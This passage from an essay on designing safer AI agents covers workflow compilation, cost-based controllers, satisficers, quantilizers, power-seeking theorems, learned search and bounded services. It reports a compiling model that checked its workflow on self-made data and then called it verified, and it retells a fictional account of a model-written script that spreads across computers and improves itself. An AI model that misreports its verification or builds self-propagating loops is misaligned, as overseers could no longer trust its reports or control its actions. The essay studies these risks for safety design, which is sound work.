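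When the compiling model had only one past run to learn from, two of the three workflows solved 4 and 2 of 10 cases, because the model had treated details of that run as part of the procedure. Three runs fixed this, although every type of request in the test had appeared in the full set of past runs. During development, one compiling model rebuilt the data it had seen, tested its workflow on that copy and reported the workflow as verified. The researchers then required workflows to get their data from the real system.

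In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) report that a compiled workflow for requesting money passed 15 of 21 tests. For another task, their system stopped without producing a workflow because the past runs did not establish how to carry out an irreversible action.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles faults in a cloud network and makes this conversion gradually. An agent investigates each new kind of fault and needs a person's approval before changing anything. Its procedure becomes a mostly fixed workflow after at least 10 successful runs without a safety violation, if at least 90% of runs took the same actions. Code can replace the remaining model calls after at least 50 more successes, if the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent and a person has reviewed the code.

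Over eight months, the share of runs with no model calls rose from zero to about 45%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. These figures come from one company and have no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the saving.

Malik argues that each step toward fixed code preserves or improves safety, because the workflow becomes easier to reproduce and to check beforehand. But a reproducible workflow also repeats its mistakes. By the same 3/*n* rule, a workflow that succeeds 50 times in a row could still have a failure rate of almost 6%. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on the person who reviews the code and on the tests, which the system generates from past successes.

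### Getting the costs and states right

Vatsa and Eiers's policy for failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, shows how much a controller's decisions can depend on the loss assigned to each outcome. A test may fail because a recent change broke something or because of a random glitch. The controller can dismiss the failure, undo the change or refer the matter to a person, and it may rerun the test first. Vatsa and Eiers assigned a loss of two hours of developer time to dismissing a real fault, one hour to an unnecessary undo and a quarter of an hour to a referral. If *b* is the probability of a real fault, the expected losses in hours are 2*b* for dismissing, 1 − *b* for undoing and 0.25 for referring. The controller therefore dismisses the failure when *b* is below 0.125, undoes the change when *b* is above 0.75 and refers everything in between.

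Suppose a missed fault really wastes eight hours, but the controller assumes two. At *b* = 0.1, it calculates an expected loss of 0.2 hours from dismissing the failure, which is less than the 0.25 hours a referral takes, so it dismisses the failure. The true expected loss is 0.8 hours. A reviewer can see the two-hour figure and dispute it before the controller runs, and correcting it requires no new data. If nobody corrects it, the controller will make the same mistake every time.

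An objective can also leave out something that matters. An early SymPy controller, whose objective counted tokens, cut token use by 36.5%, but more than half of that saving came from 12 runs in which the agent gave up at the first step.

A fact missing from the states is harder to notice than a wrong price because it appears nowhere in the table. If the telecom states did not record a locked SIM card, for example, the controller would keep sending checks to a customer whom only a human could help. Vatsa and Eiers prove that if conversations sharing a state never differ by more than ε in the best achievable cost after any given move, a policy based on each state's average costs loses at most 2ε per decision. But a builder who has overlooked a fact is unlikely to know how large ε is.

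A reviewer can also inspect the programs from *Compiled AI* and the workflows from past runs, but these contain no separate list of costs. The reviewer can see what the code does, but has to work out from the specification or the old runs whether that is what anyone wanted.

None of these results adapts by itself. In Malik's system, a fixed workflow broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system automatically returned that step to a language model until the workflow had run cleanly for a while. Vatsa and Eiers warn that people who often deal with a fixed policy could learn how it decides and exploit it. They suggest adding finished conversations to the counts so that the policy keeps learning, but each update would produce a policy that nobody had reviewed.

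Handing unfamiliar cases to a model keeps the agent useful, but those unforeseen cases are then handled by the part nobody can inspect. In a Bellman language model, the model has all its usual tools on those turns. The controller blocks the model from passing a customer to a human too early, but only three times per conversation.

A builder can keep some of the flexibility of searching during use by rerunning the optimizer on a schedule and having a person approve each new result. The shop could run its solver every night, and the owner could review the new ordering line in the morning. This works if prices change more slowly than the owner can review new lines, which is realistic for a shop. An aircraft seconds from a collision has no time for human approval.

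## Is a controller that accepts "good enough" safer than one that maximizes?

The shop owner can review each new ordering line in the morning, but many agents make decisions too often for a person to review each one. A builder can instead keep the search and have the controller accept any answer that is good enough. A controller that keeps trying options until one passes is no longer fixed. The hope is that an agent looking for a good enough plan is less likely to find an extraordinary and harmful one than an agent looking for the best plan.

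### Simon's stopping rule

Satisficing began as a description of how people choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations economists assumed, such as putting a value on every possible outcome. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and he called the dividing line the aspiration level.

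One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who would be content with $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. If the offers are $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000, the seller takes the $16,000 and never sees the last one. Stopping at the first acceptable option saves a lot of work when there are many options. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. He could examine fewer than 100 by looking only for a clearly winning position.

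The aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, so the search eventually ends. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) simulated managers who each worked on part of a company's problem and adjusted their levels this way. When the parts depended heavily on one another, the levels swung up and down, sometimes below zero, and the managers searched so intensely that they could destabilize the company. A builder who wants predictable behavior therefore has a reason to fix the level in advance.

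Accepting "good enough" doesn't always reduce performance. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and found that this approach usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not.

### What a threshold lets through

None of this was designed to improve safety. A threshold alone is a weak safety measure because it rejects only options that score badly. Suppose the shop's agent may use any plan to restock, as long as the 100 units cost at most $450. Of the 41 baskets from approved suppliers, 11 meet that limit, but so does the $300 order from C, the supplier the owner excluded. The agent could also meet it by inventing a competing bid to talk the suppliers down to $250, which is the plan a maximizer would choose.

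The agent's choice depends on the order in which it examines plans, which the threshold does not affect. If it starts with ordinary baskets, it stops at one of those. If its planner lists the cheapest plans first, it chooses the invented bid, as a maximizer would.

A strict threshold can be even worse. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, and points out that if the threshold is higher than the second-best option's average, only the best option is satisfactory. If the shop owner lowered the limit to $300, no honest basket would pass, leaving only the order from C and the invented bid.

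A satisficer can also become a maximizer by being too careful. If it looks for the plan most likely to meet the threshold, it is maximizing the probability of success. It might also build a maximizer or hand the task to one, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result.

If the controller chooses at random among the options that pass, its choice no longer depends on their order. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. It does well if only a small share of states have false rewards. If the share is 1%, the threshold that gives the best guarantee is 1 − √0.01, or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this requires honest options to outnumber false ones among those that pass, which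 may not be true of a list produced by a clever planner.

### Sampling from trusted behavior

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed drawing the options from behavior that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which is how likely a trusted source, such as people doing the same job, is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks these actions by their score on its objective, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in that distribution.

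Suppose the shop has records of 10,000 restocking orders its clerks placed. In one of them, the clerk invented a competing bid, and that order saved the most money. A quantilizer with q = 1% keeps the 100 orders that saved the most, including the dishonest one, and copies one of them at random.

| Agent | Chance of inventing a bid |
|---|---|
| Imitates the clerks (q = 100%) | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.1% |
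| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 1% |
| Picks the cheapest order on record | 100% |

The general bound follows from one fact. Keeping only a fraction q of the base distribution and scaling it back up to 100% multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm action a does, which is never negative. The expected harm is then

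Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the base distribution. When q is 1%, a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution has a probability of at most 1% under the quantilizer, and it reaches 1% only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%.

This is attractive because nobody has to know which actions are harmful or how the objective is wrong. A threshold does not limit harm in this way. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy within this limit on harm does better on the objective.

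A builder can get a similar effect by drawing 100 actions from the base distribution and keeping the best. The chance that they include a harmful action that comes up, on average, once in 10,000 draws is just under 1%. But a very small q requires a very large number of draws.

### What the bound assumes

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If clerks invented bids in 1 order out of 100, a 1% quantilizer might invent them in every order without violating the bound. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. It also describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

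Making q smaller may not even improve results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when large errors in the score are fairly common, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the intended goal. With a correlation of 0.99, avoiding this risk means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, the problem is much milder.

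The bound also counts only harm, though ordinary actions may have hidden benefits too. Suppose half the clerks' orders improve the shop's reputation by an amount worth $1,000, the other half damage it by the same amount, and neither effect shows up in the accounts. On average, these effects cancel out. But if the cheapest 1% of orders all come from the damaging half, the quantilizer loses $1,000 every time. The bound still holds, but the clerks' expected harm, not counting the benefits, is $500 an order, so the limit is $50,000, which is too high to be useful.

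Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that in such cases a quantilizer has the best guarantee if hidden effects can be very bad but only slightly good. If they can be very good but only slightly bad, either imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences. That makes a quantilizer more promising as a narrow search component than as a whole agent.

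Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's score differed from the designer's goal. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line but got points for being far to the right, so a learner that maximized points stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

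Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play did better than the maximizing learner in all three games. A 1% quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. There is therefore better evidence that quantilizers avoid a maximizer's mistakes than that they improve on copying people. The guarantee applied only in pinball.

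### Many decisions in a row

Small risks accumulate over a year of restocking, just as a model's mistakes do over a long task. If each order carries an independent 1% risk of an invented bid, the chance of at least one in 100 orders is about 63%. But if the harms from each order add up, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the expected harm from the clerks over the same 100 orders.

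The bound fails when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose clerks place a very large order 1 time in 100, independently each time, and three in a row would empty the shop's bank account. Clerks would do this once in a million sets of three orders. But very large orders get the best price per unit, so they make up the top 1%. A 1% quantilizer therefore places one every time and always empties the account by its third order.

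The builder can instead have the quantilizer choose all three orders as one plan. The chance of the disaster is then at most 100 times one in a million, or 1 in 10,000. The gain is also smaller, because the agent makes one 1% selection for the three orders together instead of one for each. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for quantilizing many-step decisions, but it assumes that the costs of different steps are independent, which is not true in this example.

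Handing a task to a maximizer is also a single decision with lasting effects. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. The bound supports this argument as long as people rarely hand tasks to maximizers. But if clerks routinely pass difficult orders to a powerful AI agent, the quantilizer may often do the same. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers when it improves itself or builds new agents.

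### Aiming for a target range

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that instead aims for a result inside a target range, where neither more nor less is better. This range, called an aspiration set, can cover several quantities at once. In the paper's fruit-buying example, the set contains every purchase of ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €10. The agent has to make the expected total fall inside the set.

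The agent does this by using the overall target to set a new one at each step. Suppose the shop wants its expected purchases over two days to total 95 to 105 units. Today it can order 50, 80 or 110 units, and tomorrow any number from 0 to 40.

| Today's order | Possible two-day total | Two-day target after this order | Target for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 to 90 | 80 to 90 | 30 to 40 |
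| 80 | 80 to 120 | 95 to 105 | 15 to 25 |
| 110 | 110 to 150 | 110 to 120 | 0 to 10 |

1. For each order, the agent works out which totals would still be possible afterwards.
2. If the target doesn't fit into that range, the agent shifts it until it does, and shrinks it if necessary. After an order of 50, the target moves down to 80 to 90.
3. The agent gives each order a probability, so that the average of the shifted targets lies within the original one. It can order 80 every time, or choose between 50 and 110 by tossing a coin.
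4. After placing the order, it subtracts what it has bought, and the rest becomes tomorrow's target.

If a supplier may fail to deliver, the agent sets a target for each possible outcome so that the probability-weighted average of these targets falls within the target for the order. Dima and colleagues prove that if the agent can meet the original target, it can also meet every later target, and the expected total will fall within the original target.

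The guarantee covers only the average. An agent that tosses the coin buys 80 to 90 units half the time and 110 to 120 the other half, but never the 100 the owner intended. Because the agent can choose among the ways of meeting its target, a builder can add a preference for plans whose results vary little, which favors ordering 80.

The same freedom leaves room for safety criteria. One is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Another is to avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunctioning or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. They suggest choosing actions at random, using the criteria to make some more likely than others.

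A target can also limit the probability of particular events. The owner could ask for at least a 95% chance that the shelves are full on Friday and at most a 1% chance of spending more than $500. Because 95% is enough, the agent has no reason to maximize that probability. But the target doesn't limit the probability of events nobody listed, such as an invented bid.

The design still involves maximizing. With a single quantity, the algorithm finds the ends of each range by computing one policy that gets as much as possible and another that gets as little as possible. A target at the top of the range would make the agent follow the maximizing policy. The method also needs an accurate model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. Dima and colleagues' experiments measure how much computation one part of the algorithm needs, not how often the agent causes harm.

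### Pac-Man and the ghost

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem that points to a property other than maximizing as what makes agents dangerous. Seeking power here means keeping many future outcomes within reach, for example by staying alive. If maximizing were the source of the danger, all these designs would help by doing less of it.

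The example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer takes the outcome worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

| Utility of death | Settings | Maximizer | Satisficer |
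|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Dies | Dies half the time |
| 5 | 2 | Survives | Dies half the time |
| 0 | 2 | Survives | Survives |

The maximizer favors survival in four settings and death in two. The satisficer favors survival in two, is indifferent in four and never favors death. Averaged over the six settings, each survives two thirds of the time, as does an agent that picks an outcome at random. Survival is common because two of the three outcomes require it.

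The theorem generalizes this count. Call a decision rule n-retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if it meets this condition: whenever a setting makes the rule favor A, there are n ways to rearrange the setting so that the rule favors B, and the rearranged settings are all different. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

number that favor B ≥ n × number that favor A

For the maximizer, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns each setting that favors death into one that favors survival, and swapping those of death and the apple turns it into a different one. Two settings favor death, so at least four must favor survival. The satisficer has no settings that favor death, so it meets the condition automatically.

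Turner and Tadepalli show that the same tendency holds for agents that minimize utility, agents that choose better outcomes only somewhat more often, and agents that draw several options at random and take the best. The tendency grows with the number of outcomes that depend on staying in the game. Changing the utilities can redirect all of these rules.

Quantilizers are on the list too, but only with a base distribution that treats all outcomes alike. That condition matters because a quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution, not from accepting less than the best. If people doing a job resist being replaced 1 time in 10,000, a 1% quantilizer that uses their behavior as its base distribution resists at most 1% of the time, whatever its objective.

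### Escaping the theorem, and what it leaves open

A rule that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the utilities doesn't affect it. An agent that picks an outcome at random also ignores the utilities but still usually survives, so the rule must also be tied to an outcome that doesn't keep options open. The shop's written ordering line is tied to one order in this way, but nobody can give it a new task without rewriting it.

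Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a game-playing program that explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. A program that explores better can learn to fetch whichever item its trainers reward, and many of those rewards will make it leave the room. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them, which would make this property hard to give up.

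The theorem counts settings and doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. A designer chooses an objective for a reason, and it may be one of the minority that don't favor keeping options open. For example, the maximizer dies every time in the setting where death is worth 10. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent could gain power in the real world, or that this would hurt anyone. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power. They add that the results are less worrying when someone can redirect only an agent's immediate actions, not the final outcomes.

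The shop's solver is also retargetable, since it picks a different basket if the owner changes the prices. But every setting leads to one of the same 41 baskets, none of which helps the solver avoid being switched off. Components like this one may still, when combined, pursue a goal that none of them has alone. If the owner lets the solver negotiate with suppliers and hire other agents, many more objectives will favor plans that keep it running, whether it looks for the cheapest plan or stops at the first one under $500.

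## Can the whole agent pursue goals when its controller does not?

An agent can work steadily toward a result that nobody chose even when every component stays within its limits and the controller only follows rules. The controller may join simple steps into a search, a component may return a plan that behaves like an agent once something carries it out, or training may have built a search into a component. The danger is harder to notice in these cases than in a solver that can negotiate with suppliers and hire other agents, which a reviewer would probably notice because the solver is no longer narrow.

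### Simple steps that add up to a search

Suppose the shop emails its customers an offer every week. A language model writes one new version of the email, a counter totals the sales from the old and new versions, and a rule keeps whichever sold more. The next week, the model writes a variation of the winner. No single step is a search, but repeating them amounts to hill climbing, which Soar also carries out without a programmed routine for it.

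This search optimizes for weekly sales, not honesty. If the model once writes "only three left" when 80 are in stock, and that version sells more, the rule keeps the line. This can happen even if neither the model nor the rule aims to deceive customers.

Such a loop can select very strongly. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, each of which halves the set of options. If the model writes ten versions a week and the rule keeps the best seller, each round gives log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. Twenty rounds give at most about 66 bits, enough to single out one option in about 10²⁰.

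Most of that power comes from basing each week's versions on the latest winner. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each takes at most 200 tries to open if each dial clicks when it is right. Without the clicks, 200 tries would almost certainly fail. If the model varied the original email every week, the shop would only be picking the best of 200 versions, which supplies at most 7.6 bits. A real email loop falls well short of 66 bits because the versions resemble one another, sales depend partly on luck, and a later change can undo an earlier one.

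A controller that runs this loop isn't fixed, and a builder who wrote it as one program would see that. But the loop could be split among programs that each look like routine office software. One might store sales figures, another might choose last month's best email as a template, and a third might prompt the model to vary the template. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between rational maximizing and reactive behavior shaped by blind evolution. A reviewer therefore has to trace where the results go, as well as read each component.

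### Answers that become agents

The email loop needs a cycle somewhere in the shop's own code, but a component's answer can also contain one. Suppose the shop replaces its solver with a language model that writes an ordering script, and the controller runs whatever script comes back. The script could check C's prices every hour, cancel earlier orders and ask the model for further ideas, even though the controller called the model only once.

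*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story with commentary that appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2022, develops this possibility. Its main character has built a language model that seems safe because of what it lacks. It has no wants and no memory between calls, and one pass through the network does about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It doesn't know what computer it runs on. The story goes as follows:

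1. The builder asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online.
2. The builder asks for a better way. The model answers with a script of a few lines.
3. The script would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.
4. The builder reads the script and decides not to run it.
5. The story then imagines what might have happened otherwise. The programs might crash, or place a pile of unwanted orders. But one call might notice that the programs are poorly coordinated and suggest telling each one how much time remains. To add that, another call has to write a new version of the whole script, which later calls can improve in turn.
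6. The programs spread across the builder's computers. One group starts storing its results in a database, becomes better organized than the others and shuts them down.

By the end, a system is improving itself although the model has not changed and no single call made a long plan. The system is "not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". The model wrote the script because training had made it good at answering questions, and a program that keeps trying ideas is a good answer to this question. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, since it could suggest calling a different model. The essay concludes that the danger comes from very strong optimization over a broad range of options, and that the agent part can be crude because it only has to "pump the optimality machine".

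One reader commented that the essay was "more like a story than an argument" and objected to separating planning from execution, because anyone carrying out a plan has to keep thinking along the way. The author replied that the story does not separate them, since the programs query the model for each new step when they need it. That answers the objection about planning better than the complaint that the essay is more story than argument. Each step in the story is conceivable, but the author also writes that code is fragile and that a lot would have to go right.

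Another reader asked why a model with no conception of itself would notice its role in a larger system. The author answered that the prompt can describe that role. If a prompt describes the model as one of many calls in a program for getting paperclips, a sensible reply will deal with how the calls work together.

In the exchange most useful to designers of confined search, a reader pointed out that measuring a piece of wood with extreme precision takes a lot of optimization but produces only a harmless number on paper. The author agreed and explained that the limited domain leaves little room for anything else. The shortest program that would get the measurement made, however, might be dangerous. By this reasoning, the shop's original solver is safe because it can return only two whole numbers. A model that writes scripts has no such protection. A builder who needs plans could allow fixed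 lists of tool calls and forbid loops and calls to a model, but the plan then couldn't react to events.

Another reader objected that the builder had relied entirely on the model's deficiencies, and that a much larger model would predictably be unsafe. The author thought most of the listed limits came from the kind of training, not the model's size. Training and harnesses have since changed, and several of those limits no longer apply. Models now write thousands of words of reasoning before answering, harnesses give them memory, and coding agents routinely run model-written commands. The self-improving takeover is still fiction, but the builder's caution in step 4 is no longer typical.

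### When training favors search

A reviewer can look for a loop in the controller's data or a program in a component's answer. Learned search is harder to find because it exists only in a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training might produce it.

In their model, training can improve a network in two ways. It can tune the network's response to each situation in advance, or it can build a search that works out a response when the situation arises. P is the total optimization power of the training, in bits. N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different response. x is the power of the search that the network runs in each situation, and f(x) is the training power needed to build that search. Training has to divide whatever is left, P − f(x), among the N situations, whereas the search can put all its x bits into the situation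 at hand. The best amount of search is therefore

x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x))/N + x], where f(x) cannot exceed P

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. For illustration, let f(x) = x² and P = 1,000. The expression in brackets then rises until x = N/2 and falls beyond it.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation from tuning | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
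| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |

With 10 situations, a search is barely worth building. With 40, the search supplies more than half of the total. Once N passes 63, it is best to use all the training power for the search, and x stays at about 31.6 because none is left to increase it.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the assumptions are questionable. Real situations overlap, so tuning a response to one also helps with others, and a network can do only so much computation each time it runs. But they give a separate reason to expect search. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than a list of every turn in one very long route, so training that favors simple networks might produce a maze solver even from a single maze. A penalty on computing time works against search, because it favors working out answers in advance.

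They also suggest two ways to make learned search less likely, and confined designs can use both. One is to restrict the task, which lowers N, and they mention Drexler's proposal for many separate services as a way to do this. The other is to program the search explicitly and have the network supply only the objective. The formula does not capture this second benefit, since it always counts more power as better. But suppose the task with 40 situations needs 35 bits in each. Tuning alone gives 25, so training has to build a search. If a programmed tree search already supplies 20, tuning can easily cover the other 15. Drexler similarly expects that a system trained with access to an efficient outside tool will not develop its own version.

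A programmed search can still pursue the wrong goal if the score it uses is learned. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore fit the training equally well. In a building with blue doors, a search using a score learned in those mazes may head efficiently for a red bucket. A programmer can read the search code without discovering this, because the mistake is in the learned score.

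The other safeguard, a narrow task, is weaker than it looks for agents built on language models. The toy model's result depends on N, the variety of situations in training, and giving a trained component a narrow task does not lower N. The customs pipeline gives its model narrow work, but the model had already learned from an enormous variety of text. To lower N, the builder would have to train a network on customs codes alone.

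### What researchers have found inside networks

The clearest case of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a small network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planner in its code. Certain units in the network represent future moves by encoding the direction a box will take from each square. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so that an alternative can form. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

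To check that the network uses this map, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path units had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining units. There were more path units than remaining units, but erasing only an equal number of path units still caused a fall of 41.3%. When they edited the units for box moves, the network made the move they had chosen 86% of the time. So training can produce a planner that nobody programmed, and researchers can partly interpret it, at least in a small network that plays on a grid.

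Findings about language models are more limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it", it wrote one ending in "rabbit". Internal features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line. Changing the feature for the planned word changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as some evidence that a model can try out alternatives before acting, within a single line.

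Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in the Qwen-3 family. They say a model plans only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose correctly, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it do worse. When they tested rhyming, they could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. They concluded that these models have separate mechanisms for different tasks rather than a general planner.

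Stored information can be mistaken for a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) predicted the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in large models from three families. Replacing that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models went back to the rhyming word in the first line. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a smaller Gemma model completes the "grab it" couplet by improvising. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that a model's internal state may reveal valid options the model did not take, but that this could reflect knowledge of the task as well as a search during the run.

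Language models may do much of their searching in their written reasoning. Experiments in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggest that models are unlikely to have worked out a whole line of reasoning before they start writing it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built search trees from the reasoning that 14 models wrote while playing four-in-a-row, a board game. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, compared with 4 to 6 for people. Their choices were also easier to predict from a formula that ignored everything after the first move. Even so, models that considered more moves won more often, and one model won more often when its reasoning-effort setting was higher. A harness can record search that is written out, although the models did not always act on what they wrote.

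Theory suggests that transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn deeper search. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 129 steps with ten layers, and can learn to do so from suitable examples of reasoning. The small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) also learned to search, by merging the sets of points reachable from each point. But they struggled more as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not help.

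None of this work found a language model with a goal that it pursues from one task to the next. That is mildly reassuring, but the rhyme and grammar tests were not designed to find one, and the models tested are much weaker than the strongest ones now in use. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan. In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses the wrong word has to continue from it, whereas in ordinary training on text the model still gets the right word as its next input.

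### The case for bounded services

Drexler thinks restrictions on the parts can hold for the whole, even when the whole can do almost anything. His Comprehensive AI Services would be a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. A shop might use separate services to forecast demand, compute orders and answer customers, and the owner could ask another service to build any that were missing. No service would be responsible for maximizing the shop's profit.

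Drexler calls the case for treating a group of rational agents as one large agent "extraordinarily weak". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some measure of utility. But a translation program can satisfy their theorem trivially, with preferences about nothing beyond turning one text into another. There is also no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents. A client with several services, unlike one who deals with a single agent, can choose which to consult. The services can also compete for a task, or one can criticize a plan that another proposes.

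He adds that a fixed function cannot negotiate, or adapt its behavior to suit another system's purposes. Learning can take place outside the function. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can pool the whole fleet's experience, train a new version on it and test that version before any car uses it. People can also monitor the boundaries between services. If a system that organizes food production called a service for making nerve poisons, a simple log of the calls would be enough to raise an alarm.

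A related proposal, bounded AI, would limit what systems can do, so that they are very useful in one domain but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters' favorite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has helped biologists greatly, but it cannot persuade people or break into computers. Where builders are unsure how close a system is to being dangerous, they would also make sure that people could notice harmful effects and stop the system in time. Bounded AI is attractive because nobody would first have to work out how to give a very powerful agent the right goals.

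This works best when useful and dangerous abilities are easy to separate. They are hard to separate in software security, because the ability to find flaws helps with both repairing and exploiting them. Medical research has a similar problem. The limit also has to apply to the whole system, since tools, memory or a loop like the one behind the shop's emails can give it abilities the model alone lacks.

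One problem for Drexler's proposal is that language models have not developed as he expected. He thought that optimizing a system for a task would remove abilities the task doesn't need, as long as those abilities had some drawback. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers, he writes, and an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. But the same language model can translate, plan a route and write software, and developers often use one general model for many different jobs.

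This also weakens the argument that services will check one another. If the service that proposes a plan and the service that criticizes it both call the same model, they may share a blind spot or a preference. They could then favor the same outcome without exchanging messages. Using models from different developers would help, though models trained on similar text may still share faults.

Drexler says the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behavior need further study. He sees particular difficulty in agents that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. His argument refutes the claim that a collection of services must act as a single agent, but builders still need a way to tell whether a particular collection will.

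### When limits on the parts carry over

The routes described above suggest three properties to check. Restricting the components should largely restrict the whole agent if no objective persists from one call to the next, each component's output is limited, and no feedback loop selects on long-run results.

A component with memory can continue a plan it began earlier. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network can perform a longer search if it can store intermediate results. A builder can prevent this by starting every call from the same state, but a preference in the network's settings would remain because every call uses them. If the customs model slightly favors low duties, that preference pushes all its choices in the same direction, and over 1,000 products the 3.3-bit limit on each choice adds up to about 3,300 bits. The builder can check the code to confirm that a component has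 no memory, but has to test its behavior to detect a preference.

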